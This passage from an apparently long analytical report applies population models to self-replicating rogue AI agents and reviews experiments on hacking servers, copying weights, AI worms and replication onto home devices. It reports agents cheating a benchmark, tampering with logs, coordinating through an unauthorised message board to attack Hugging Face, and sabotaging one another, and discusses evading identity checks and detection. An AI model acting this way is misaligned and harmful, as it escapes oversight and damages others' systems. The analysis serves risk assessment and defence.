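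Gains may also stop beyond some size. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had up to 30 agents debate exam questions. On one hard multiple-choice test, 30 debating agents produced no more variety in their answers than one did, because they converged on the same answer. Most of the models were small and they only answered questions, but agents that all search in the same place would also add little to a joint attempt. Crawley and Tanaka model this limit by letting useful work level off at a scale of about 1,500 agents. The threshold in their example then rises from 463 to about 550, and if β is below 0.026, the population shrinks at every size.

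Coordination could even make large groups less effective than smaller ones. In *MECoBench* (2026), a set of tasks in simulated physical environments, performance rose as the first agents joined, then levelled off and fell as teams grew towards five. When Crawley and Tanaka assume that pattern with a peak at 1,500 agents, the population grows only between about 760 and 2,610 agents. They call 2,610 an upper threshold, but it is also an endemic equilibrium, because the population grows just below it and shrinks just above it. Coordination would then limit the population while most machines were still free. This limit seems unlikely to last, because surplus agents could sit idle or form separate groups. Crawley and Tanaka say the bottleneck version would then fit better.

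Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, concludes that parallel agents mostly solve problems faster, and that their gains on harder problems diminish very quickly. The small values of β support the second conclusion. For population growth, however, speed may matter as much as success. Because b = κp/τ, a group that finishes attempts in half the time doubles its addition rate, while the daily removal rate stays the same. That would be enough for the 16 agents in the example to replace their losses, even if their success rate stayed at 10%. Zhan and colleagues found that larger groups worked faster on pandoc, where 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests at the half-hour check, while 32 agents first reached that level at one hour and eight agents at an hour and a half. Crawley and Tanaka hold τ fixed, so their model may understate the benefit of larger groups.

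The evidence makes it plausible that larger groups spread more easily, at least up to some size. It is unknown whether the effect is strong enough to create a threshold, because nobody has published p(N) for the task of adding agents.

### Testing and limiting the size of groups

Crawley and Tanaka propose measuring this threshold. In "ecological red teaming", developers would run groups of increasing size in controlled environments and record how often they succeed at hacking or at copying their own weights out. They would also estimate how many agents the captured resources could support and how quickly defenders would shut those agents down. Under "population pacing", developers would gradually increase the number of deployed agents, keep it below the estimated threshold, and repeat the estimate for every new generation of models. Testing already lags far behind use. OpenAI ran about 10,000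 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but its published group results on security-related tasks stop at 16 agents.

Others have reached similar ideas in different ways. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that large swarms should be outlawed because people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. This limit doesn't require estimating a threshold, but it would also ban a lot of harmless work.

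Population pacing depends on estimating the threshold, which will be hard. A developer can measure p(N) in a sealed test, but κ and μ depend on machines and defenders outside the test. If β is as uncertain as it is on SEC-Bench Pro, a cautious developer would have to limit groups to fewer than 90 agents, even though the true threshold might be 1,800.

A limit on deployments also doesn't limit the number of agents at large. Suppose a developer never runs more than 16 agents together, but ten a week escape and join those already outside. With week-long attempts, κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, the average rogue population would pass 463 in about 16 months. After that, stopping the escapes would no longer be enough to make the population shrink.

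## How close have AI agents come to sustaining a population of copies?

AI agents can now set up a working model on another machine when researchers supply vulnerable machines and nobody tries to stop them, and their copies can sometimes do the same. Several teams have measured how often a single agent succeeds since 2025, but nobody has published how the size of a group affects its chance of adding agents. These results are still well short of a population that replaces its losses on the open internet, and none of the experiments tested for that.

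### From separate skills to a complete copy

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute released RepliBench, which divides self-replication into separate tasks, such as obtaining computing power and installing a copy on it. The seven leading models the institute tested did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep access. That year a team at Fudan University also found that Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, copied itself in 70% of trials, though the team had already given it access to the target machine.

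*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reviews this earlier work and tests hacking and copying together. Researchers at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave each agent a single prompt telling it to take control of a named server and set up a working model there. They had built the servers themselves, each with one easily exploited weakness and no defences. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered requests.

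Success rates rose very quickly. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%). Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). OpenAI's models went from 0 of 47 runs with GPT-5 to 12 of 36 with GPT-5.4. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. The samples are small, but chance is very unlikely to explain the rise between the two Claude models, because their 95% confidence intervals, roughly 2% to 18% and 65% to 90%, are far apart.

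Most of the improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 already gained full control of the server in every run. Opus 4.5 also moved the model's files across in 86% of runs, but it got the model to respond in only 16%. Getting a large model to run on an unfamiliar server is mostly ordinary system administration, a skill that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve.

But the 81% is the wrong number to use for a growing population, because Claude wasn't copying itself. Claude runs on computers that its users can't access, so the agent couldn't copy Claude's weights and installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead. Any further spread would depend on Qwen, which succeeded in only 19% of its own first attempts. The best open-weight result was 33%, from the smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one data-centre GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models).

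### Can the copies make copies?

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could attack another server and install a new copy there. For Qwen3.5-122B, they saved the state of each successfully installed copy and started the next round from it, against a server with a different weakness. The last column below is one divided by the success rate, which is the average number of suitable servers an agent would have to try to add one copy.

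| Open-weight model and round | Successful runs, excluding refusals | Servers per successor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, first copy | 16 of 48 (33%) | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first copy | 9 of 47 (19%) | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second copy | 10 of 114 (9%) | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third copy | 6 of 94 (6%) | 16 |

If success declined with every generation, a population could grow at first and then die out as its later members failed to replace themselves. The data don't show whether it does, because the target changed in each round along with the copy. The later copies gained control of their servers more often (94% and 96%, compared with 64% in the first round), and the losses came during installation. Air and colleagues conclude that copies mostly keep the original's abilities.

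The third-round agents refused in 327 of 421 runs, so only 1.4% of all runs produced a working copy. The refusals matter less than this rate suggests, because they were inconsistent and often depended on how the researchers worded the task. Someone who wanted to launch a self-copying agent could choose wording that worked or retrain the model not to refuse.

In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one to India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the run while the last copy could still continue. This was a single chain, and the researchers had arranged for each agent to find the next vulnerable server at a known address.

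We can use that chain to estimate a rough upper bound on growth. Three copies in 161 minutes is about one every 54 minutes. If every agent kept copying at that pace, never failed and always had another suitable server waiting, one agent would become about 11,000 in 12 hours. Air and colleagues provide an interactive simulator for such projections, in which users choose the number of targets, the network speed and the success rate. A projection of 13,000 copies in 12 hours would imply almost the same pace, with the population doubling about every 53 minutes.

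Such a projection leaves out defenders and the search for targets. Air and colleagues themselves think finding reachable, vulnerable servers with GPUs is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* add that copying such large models would create a lot of suspicious network traffic.

As these abilities improved, two leading developers gave them less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic no longer lists autonomous replication among the capabilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that can't hold up a release. A developer might argue that replication is dangerous only in combination with other skills. But these changes mean we may learn about future improvements mainly from outside groups, which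 test models after release.

### A worm that runs on the machines it takes over

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) gave their agent a harder search problem in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built a prototype worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. It used an open-weight model to work out an attack for each machine it encountered, instead of carrying a fixed set of attacks as older worms do, and it had no advance knowledge of the network.

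The researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. Each run lasted seven days without human help. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest line of descent reached seven generations.

The worm copied itself onto almost nine in ten of the machines it took over. In the Palisade tests, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy on fewer than a third of the servers it had taken over in the first round. Software probably explains part of the difference. Guan and colleagues gave the worm ready-made tools for routine steps that small models tend to get wrong. Its copies also had less to install, because a copy on a machine without a GPU didn't run a language model and instead sent queries to one on another captured machine.

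This makes it harder to say how many agents there were. A copy without its own model was running and could help add others, so it plausibly belongs to the population under Crawley and Tanaka's rules. But it would stop working if every machine that hosted a model went offline. Guan and colleagues' claim that the worm would survive the disabling of any subset of captured machines therefore seems too strong. Twenty captured machines with only two GPUs among them would be much easier to disable than twenty self-sufficient agents.

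The worm also started with outside help, because its first agent used models on GPU machines outside the test network. Those machines stood in for victims from an earlier stage of the spread. As the worm captured machines with GPUs, the work shifted to them. The experiment therefore shows that a worm can come to run on stolen computing power, but it doesn't show that one can start from a single machine with no other resources.

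A population that grows steadily from one machine to about 21 in a week doubles every 1.6 days. Each agent adds about 0.44 agents per day, or nearly 0.6 if we allow for the shrinking number of free machines. This is far slower than one copy every 54 minutes, even though all 33 machines had at least one exploitable weakness and none had active defences. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a real network would mix a few vulnerable machines with many hardened ones. Nobody removed agents, so the removal rate m was zero and R0 (b divided by m) had no finite value.

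One result makes the future supply of vulnerable machines look larger. The worm read published security warnings and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended. A machine with every old flaw patched would therefore become a potential host again if its owner fell a few weeks behind on updates, as the SIS model assumes.

### Could copies live on cheap home devices?

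A population confined to machines with data-centre GPUs could not grow very large. Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, therefore tested cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They concluded that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and unbranded TV boxes.

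The evidence comes from several separate tests. In one, on real hardware, researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). Each box cost about $55 and had too little memory to hold the model alone. Together the boxes ran it, though slowly, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The test examined whether such boxes could host a model at all, and nothing spread between them.

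In another test, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had to set up the software for running a language model on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. The model it installed was Llama 3.1-8B, according to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), so the test is useful evidence about the skill but doesn't show Qwen reproducing itself.

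Zhou and Freeman tested spreading on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices, not on real home devices. They put a worm on one computer and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. So no model in the study could both fit on cheap devices and complete all the steps.

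Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even if they do, they will have matched a result from a network where the researchers let the worm connect to the machines without a password.

Growth would also be slow. Red Code cites Anthropic's estimates that preparing a device takes 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with the larger Gemma model. Qwen succeeded at this step about 45% of the time in the first generation and up to 84% in later ones, after agents had started leaving notes for their successors. If finding and entering devices took no time and never failed, the Qwen figures imply that each agent would add about 0.2 to 0.7 agents per day. Without losses, the population would then double every one to three days, consistent with Zhou and Freeman's own estimate that doubling would take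 days.

Later agents did better without any retraining because earlier ones had left notes on what they had learned. By contrast, Red Code reports that giving Qwen a much stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.8, made no measurable difference. On this task, experience with the specific devices seems to have helped more than general ability.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux and head of the software company CIQ, dismissed the study as "engineered to succeed", Nolan reports. He pointed out that Anthropic's own test software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He argued that even then, the experiment didn't show what the headline suggested.

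He is right that the study doesn't demonstrate a small model spreading across real devices. Zhou and Freeman don't claim that it does, though the phrase "months away" makes this easy to forget. His three complaints have different consequences. If outside software has to launch each new agent, the agents haven't fully reproduced, and their true b could be zero. The Palisade chain didn't have this problem, because each of its agents started the next one.

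The missing login mainly makes it hard to estimate how many machines agents could use. Some real devices are just as open, but we can't work out how many from a test network of eight. The explicit instruction to spread seems the least serious objection, because an agent that spreads only when instructed still has the ability, and a criminal could give the instruction. In the Palisade chain, each agent also passed the original prompt to its copy, so one instruction at the start was enough for every later generation.

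### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The incident of July 2026 involved far more agents than any of these experiments, and nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what investigators from METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found. Within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent several days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

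The agents ran in separate sandboxes, which should have isolated them from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face over six days. Earlier accounts had suggested only one or two were responsible.

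In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. The outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and focused on 7 to 13 July, according to the opening of their report, which the blog beSpacific (2026) reposted. Six days is a short time to reconstruct the work of 1,200 agents, so the numbers are more reliable than any explanation of why individual agents joined in.

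The agents' cooperation is the most informative part of the incident for a population model. They used a common board to share a cheat that worked across the whole test. Crawley and Tanaka's takeoff threshold depends on this kind of reusable discovery, so the incident makes their assumption more believable, although the agents were sharing ways to pass a test rather than ways to obtain machines.

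We learn much less about b from it, because the group could recruit only agents that OpenAI had already started, so it could not grow beyond the number of agents under test. As far as is publicly known, the model's weights never left OpenAI's computers, so stopping the runs would end the whole population, however well its members cooperated.

According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, METR concluded in May 2026 that models could already run small rogue deployments inside AI companies. But such deployments remain fragile while they depend on machines that the company can switch off.

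### Why success rates do not give R0

The experiments provide rough values for one of the three quantities in the logistic model and very little information about the other two.

| Study | Addition rate (b) | Removal rate (m) | Usable machines (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues | Up to 33% success per attempt for open-weight models; 30 to 60 minutes per copy | Not measured | Researchers supplied each vulnerable GPU server |
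| Guan and colleagues | About 0.4 to 0.6 a day | Not measured | 33 machines, all vulnerable |
| Zhou and Freeman | Perhaps 0.2 to 0.7 a day, if finding and entering devices is free | Not measured | Eight emulated devices with open access |

If each success adds one agent, R0 is the success rate multiplied by the number of suitable machines that an agent gets to try during its lifetime. The Palisade tests measured the success rate and fixed the number of machines by giving the agent a target. A population of agents that succeed 81% of the time would still die out if each agent typically found only one suitable machine before somebody shut it down, because each would add an average of 0.81 successors. Agents that succeed 6% of the time would spread if each found 20 machines, because each would add an average of 1.2.

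How often an agent finds a suitable server is unknown, and it matters far more than the agent's measured success rate. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. If detection always leads to removal and the daily chance of detection is constant, the removal rate m is about 0.07 a day and an agent lasts two weeks on average. Qwen3.6-27B succeeds in one third of its attempts. If it found a suitable server every 45 minutes, roughly the rate at which the laboratory supplied them, its copying rate b would be about 11 a day and R0 about 150. With one suitable server a day, R0 would be 4.8. With one a week, it would be 0.7 and the population would die out.

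Air and colleagues warn that copies could appear faster than defenders can respond, because a copy takes under an hour and detection takes days. That comparison is correct for an agent that already has a target. But in the example above, the population grows only if agents find a suitable server at least once every five days or so. No experiment has measured how long that search would take on the open internet.

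The ten-day figure may also be a poor guide to m. It describes intruders in general, many of whom try to stay quiet, whereas an agent running a large model on a hijacked GPU slows down the owner's work and may show up on the electricity or cloud bill. On a neglected server, the same agent might last for years. At the estimated addition rates for home devices, an agent would have to survive about one and a half to five days to replace itself. That seems achievable on a TV box that nobody monitors, though losing power once might end the agent unless it had arranged to restart.

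An agent may also need more than one cheap device to run. The logistic model assumed one agent per machine, but Zhou and Freeman needed 15 TV boxes to run one copy of Gemma. At that ratio, a million boxes would run about 67,000 agents, and losing any of its 15 boxes could disable an agent. Smaller models would need fewer boxes, but so far they have been worse at completing the chain.

Whether a population starts at all also depends on how often agents try to replicate without being told to, which these experiments left out. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite a study in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. The Hugging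 Face incident is a reason not to rely too heavily on the Institute's finding, because it shows that agents pursuing a score can do things nobody asked for. How often agents try on their own would be unimportant if someone deliberately released agents that nobody could then stop.

As of mid-October 2026, no one had demonstrated that a self-sustaining AI population existed in the wild. Red Code's 16 October account of the Anthropic study still treats autonomous AI worms as a possibility that researchers are approaching. A population of hundreds of thousands would probably have attracted attention by then. Twenty agents on neglected servers might not have, because each intrusion would look like an ordinary break-in. The lack of sightings is therefore only weak evidence that no such small group exists.

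## Would scarce hardware, costs and competition keep the population small?

Even if agents learn to copy themselves reliably, their numbers could stay low without anyone hunting them, either because an agent costs more to run than it can earn or because few machines can host one. These limits would probably restrict agents that rent computing power to run large models, but they are much weaker for agents that steal it and run small ones. Competition between rogue agents, which some people also expect to limit their numbers, reduces the total only under fairly narrow conditions.

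### What an independent agent has to earn

An agent that pays its own way needs an income. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The costs on the right are, in order, running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work. Meeting this condition keeps one agent going. To add another, it has to save a surplus, and its line lasts only if new agents start faster than existing ones disappear, which is the earlier condition that b must exceed m.

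The surplus might be thin, as two figures cited by Qu and colleagues suggest. One developer reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, puts the cost of running its M2.5 model at about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. An agent with those earnings and costs would keep about $32 a week. If it had to give a successor $240 to cover its first ten days of running costs, saving that much would take seven and a half weeks. The population would then grow only if agents lasted longer than that on average.

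Most paid work is harder than publishing blog posts. The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural designs and web apps, to a standard that a paying client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% of them when the benchmark came out, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Qu and colleagues use that figure as evidence that self-funding is still difficult, but it is now out of date. Less than a year after the benchmark's release, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 16.1%, as Inbenta's *AI Agents Now Automate 1 in 6 Freelance Jobs* reports. Neither figure measures profit, because an agent can finish a project and still spend more on computing than the client pays.

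Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* describes a Japanese project that left six agents to support themselves, with $600 each and no further instructions. Five failed and one kept going, but this is a single anecdote, and six agents are far too few to estimate a survival rate.

### Why profits might shrink as agents multiply

Better models don't necessarily make independent agents richer, because firms can use the same models. This argument comes up repeatedly in the replies to *The Agentic Clusterfuck* (2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. The post gives a probability of about 35% to something like this scenario: someone releases an open model that can cover its own computing costs, people use it to start huge numbers of money-making agents, and scams and ransomware flood the internet.

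One commenter replies that the market would be too saturated for an independent agent to survive. Firms buy computing power, storage and electricity in bulk and already have customers. They can start another AI worker for less than the independent agent spends on keeping itself running, so they would win the work. Another commenter hopes that profit margins would narrow quickly once everyone tried this, and a third expects an equilibrium because too many agents would deprive each other of resources.

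There is good evidence that firms can run models more cheaply than rogue agents can. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that chips have to load a model's weights from memory for every step of text they generate, and that a company can use each load for all the users it is serving at once. By Epoch AI's basic formula, a rack of 72 chips running the open model Kimi K2.6 produces about 109,000 tokens (pieces of text) a second for 100 users and about 670,000 for 870 users, or six times as much text from the same hardware. Rogue agents could get some of this advantage by sharing a copy of the model, but then a single shutdown would stop every agent using it.

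Computing power may also become too expensive for rogue agents that run on weaker models. Dwarkesh Patel's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* reports that its price on the open rental market has risen by more than 40% since February 2026. Patel estimates that if one H100, a common data-centre chip, could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price. Rents would then approach what the best models can earn from a chip, which is more than a weaker model could afford. Patel admits that forecasts of scarcity have often been wrong, but Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year while capacity grows 3.4-fold, which makes a shortage plausible for now.

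A rough calculation shows how a limited market could produce a stable level. Suppose that all rogue agents together can earn Y dollars a day, however many of them there are. Each agent costs C dollars a day to run and F dollars to start. The population levels off when each agent's surplus just pays for replacing the agents that disappear:

Y/N = C + mF, so N* = Y/(C + mF)

At a dollar an hour, C is $24 a day. If F is again $240 and m is 0.10 a day, each agent has to earn $48 a day. A combined income of $1 billion a year would support about 57,000 agents. If each agent instead had to rent a chip at $250,000 a year, and starting an agent still cost as much as running it for ten days, the same income would support about 2,000.

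### Crime and theft as ways around the market

Lawful firms would not compete with rogue agents for every source of income. One commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* suggests building a lawful system to take the easy opportunities before rogue agents can, but concedes that lawful businesses would not use up the opportunities for scams and ransomware. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent optimising its revenue might discover that illegal work pays better, even if nobody designed it for crime.

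Proponents of the saturation argument can reply that cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would run criminal agents more cheaply too. This is probably right for large operations. But an agent with no owner only has to cover its costs and occasionally fund a successor, so it could survive on returns too small to interest a gang, which wants a profit after paying for its agents.

Margins might also fall more slowly than the saturation argument assumes. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers put three to eight agents into a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without one still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Agents that colluded this way in a criminal market could keep prices up, although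 in a lawful market a cheaper firm could still undercut them.

Another result from the same study supports the saturation argument. When researchers asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Rogue agents running the same model might similarly crowd into the same fraud and exhaust it long before trying the alternatives.

Qu and colleagues answer sceptics by noting that an agent doesn't need to be profitable at everything, since it could earn enough in one narrow field or only some of the time. That is a good reason to expect some self-funding agents eventually, but it gives little reason to expect many, because a narrow field has a small Y. They make a similar concession when they say that control by cloud companies and governments affects "prevalence, not existence", since the dispute over population size is about prevalence.

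A rogue agent may have trouble spending its money because banks ask customers to prove who they are. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether agents can fool a simple identity check with a fabricated ID and a matching selfie, an ability it considers crucial for rogue agents to use traditional finance. Qu and colleagues describe how agents could avoid these checks by using cryptocurrency, since control of a wallet depends on a cryptographic key rather than a verified identity. Some companies that sell access to models or servers already accept cryptocurrency. Identity checks therefore narrow an agent's choice of suppliers and probably raise its costs, but they don't keep it out of the economy.

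An agent that steals computing power avoids both the rent and the identity check. The worm that Guan and colleagues built eventually ran its model on machines it had captured, so the machines' owners paid for its computing. In the formula for N*, both C and F then drop towards zero, and income from customers no longer limits the population. Its size depends instead on how many suitable machines there are and how soon their owners notice.

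If computing power became 15 times more expensive, stealing it would become more attractive, but owners would also have more reason to check what their chips were doing. The extra checking would probably protect expensive data centres better than neglected office servers and home devices.

### How many machines can host an agent?

Large models are awkward to move. In *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Landymore quotes an interview about the Palisade replication tests with Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity. O'Reilly pointed to the "noise" an agent would make by sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every machine it hacked. He said that, for a skilled attacker, this would be like walking through a china shop while swinging a ball and chain. Another expert told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's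 Mythos could not currently copy itself because it needs too many resources.

A model's size affects the addition rate as well as the risk of detection. Sending 100 gigabytes takes about 13 minutes over an office connection of one gigabit a second, and about 11 hours over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second.

Model size also limits K. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, and Epoch AI puts its weights at 500 gigabytes, so one copy needs the memory of three Nvidia GB200 chips or two GB300s. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these chips, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Together they could hold about 1.4 million copies of the model if nobody else used them. If prices and security confined rogue agents to 1% of the chips, they would have room for about 14,000 copies.

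Even a small share of the world's chips could eventually run a large number of agents. If capacity keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, 1% of it would hold more than 500,000 copies of the same model three years later. Several agents can also share each copy, just as a company's customers share copies of its model.

Smaller models avoid much of the problem. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 467* that the worm's model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and it needs no outside company that could cut it off. A model with 9 billion parameters, like the Qwen model in Zhou and Freeman's tests, takes up about 4.5 gigabytes at the same compression as Kimi, and the slow home connection could send it in half an hour. Small models can run on many more machines (a higher K), but they succeed less often at taking them over (a lower b), at least until they improve.

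Small agents are still conspicuous. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, another LessWrong post, calls them "resource hogs" but adds that they could work more slowly to be less noticeable. An agent that worked at a third of its former pace would also create new agents about a third as fast, so its R0 would rise only if it lasted more than three times as long.

However, conspicuous traffic raises m only if somebody is watching and then acts. O'Reilly's own comparison was with companies that have at least "a medium level of monitoring".

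### A scenario with a ceiling of a few million

Alvin Ånestrand's scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* explores how such limits might affect rogue AIs. It branches off from *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of AI development. The first wave of rogue AIs begins in mid-2026, when a developer releases a sufficiently capable open model. By November 2026, about 100,000 instances are running, 70% of them trying to earn money. In early 2027 a much stronger model, the fictional Agent-2, leaks and replaces most of the earlier ones, and the population reaches about a million.

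In a comment below the scenario, Ånestrand explains that Agent-2, which is roughly at human level on many tasks, is too large for the population to exceed a few million instances. This hardware limit is a ceiling in the sense of K, and a generous one, judging by the figures for Kimi K2.6. If Agent-2 were only as big as Kimi and each instance needed its own copy, a few million instances would have needed more than all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025.

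The scenario doesn't show that a population would stay at that level if left alone, because governments and AI companies spend most of the scenario tracking down rogue AIs, starting with the most harmful, and new laws make cloud companies verify their customers. The population still grows tenfold in a few months. Many agents get past the identity checks by hacking, or by paying, persuading or deceiving people to get their help.

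Its dates were also too early, since nobody had found such a population by mid-October 2026. That error has little bearing on the ceiling, which depends on the size of the model and the supply of chips rather than on when the first wave starts.

### Would rival agents hold each other down?

The commenter who expects agents to deprive each other of resources is describing the logistic model. In the earlier example with a million machines, that model had a high equilibrium of 667,000 agents. The same commenter predicts that someone will find the first self-replicating AI worm in the wild by July 2027.

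A more interesting possibility is that different strains of agents, running different models or pursuing different goals, compete. The Lotka–Volterra model, which ecologists use for species that need the same food or space, adds one term to the logistic equation. For two otherwise identical strains it reads

dN₁/dt = rN₁[1 − (N₁ + aN₂)/K]

dN₂/dt = rN₂[1 − (N₂ + aN₁)/K]

Here r is the early growth rate and K is the level that either strain could reach alone. The competition coefficient, a, measures how much an agent of the other strain slows a strain's growth, compared with an agent of the same strain. If a is 0.5, two agents of the other strain have the same effect as one of the same strain. Both strains stop growing when each has K/(1 + a) agents. With removals, r becomes b − m and the stable level N* replaces K, but the comparison stays the same.

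| Competition coefficient (a) | First strain | Second strain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 667,000 | 667,000 | 1,333,000 |
| 0.9 | 526,000 | 526,000 | 1,053,000 |
| 1 | any split | any split | 1,000,000 |
| 1.5 | 1,000,000 (the winner) | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Competition makes each strain smaller, but the final total is never below what one strain would have reached alone. When a is below 1, the total is higher because each strain can use some machines that the other can't. For example, one might run in data centres and the other on home devices. When a is above 1, whichever strain gets ahead drives out the other and grows to K.

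The total can fall if rivals destroy each other. In the example of a million machines, with b at 0.30 and m at 0.10 a day, agents might also shut down members of the other strain. If this adds a daily loss of 0.30 times the share of machines that the other strain holds, two equally large strains would total about 444,000, a third fewer than one strain alone. But these attacks raise a to 2, which makes the balance unstable. If one strain started with a lead of 1%, it would be nearly alone after about three months, and the total would climb back towards 667,000.

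Fighting would keep the population down permanently only if new rivals kept arriving or agents also attacked members of their own strain. If every agent attacked every other agent at that rate, the population would settle at about 333,000.

If the winner takes over the loser's machine, one agent replaces another and the total doesn't change. Ordinary malware already works this way. Mirai, which took over home routers and cameras in 2016, shut down competing malware on the devices it infected, which benefited Mirai's operators but not the devices' owners.

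Anthropic's August 2026 study is the best evidence that AI agents would fight. Researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model the job of rewriting a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and used self-replicating malware. Since all three ran the same model, conflicting instructions were enough to make members of one strain fight each other, and that kind of fighting could permanently lower the total population.

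Competing agents can also waste resources without sabotaging each other. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. If rogue agents behaved like this, the same machines would support fewer of them. A shared message board might solve the problem, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had already set one up.

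The fighting depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran the rewriting test 120 times with each model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours, while 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace, so stronger models were not simply more peaceful. *AI Agent Economics (2026)* also found cooperation under scarcity. Its agents traded resources, temporarily supported each other and negotiated over opportunities without being instructed to.

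In many of the truces, the Claude agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to settle the matter. Rogue agents would have no such human to ask. But in several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a performance contest between the three versions of the program, and the losers gave up their own assignments.

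## What holds disease, crime, spam and old computer worms at their present levels?

People who expect rogue agents to become a bearable nuisance usually reason from nuisances we already live with. Sourbut calls present cybercrime largely manageable, but also says that much of the defence consists of finding weaknesses as soon as attackers do and patching them. If that work is what keeps cybercrime manageable, its present level is a poor guide to the level it would reach without it. The same doubt applies to disease, crime and spam. How reassuring each one is depends on what limits it, how much that limit relies on continuing human effort, and whether the pathogens, criminals or spammers become more effective as their numbers grow.

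### Malaria, and what immunity is worth

How common a disease becomes depends heavily on whether its hosts become immune. In the SIS model, which has no immunity, an R0 of 15 would leave 93% of hosts infected. Measles has an R0 of roughly that size, but its survivors become immune and it depends on births for new hosts. The share infected at any time is therefore only about

(D/L)(1 − 1/R0)

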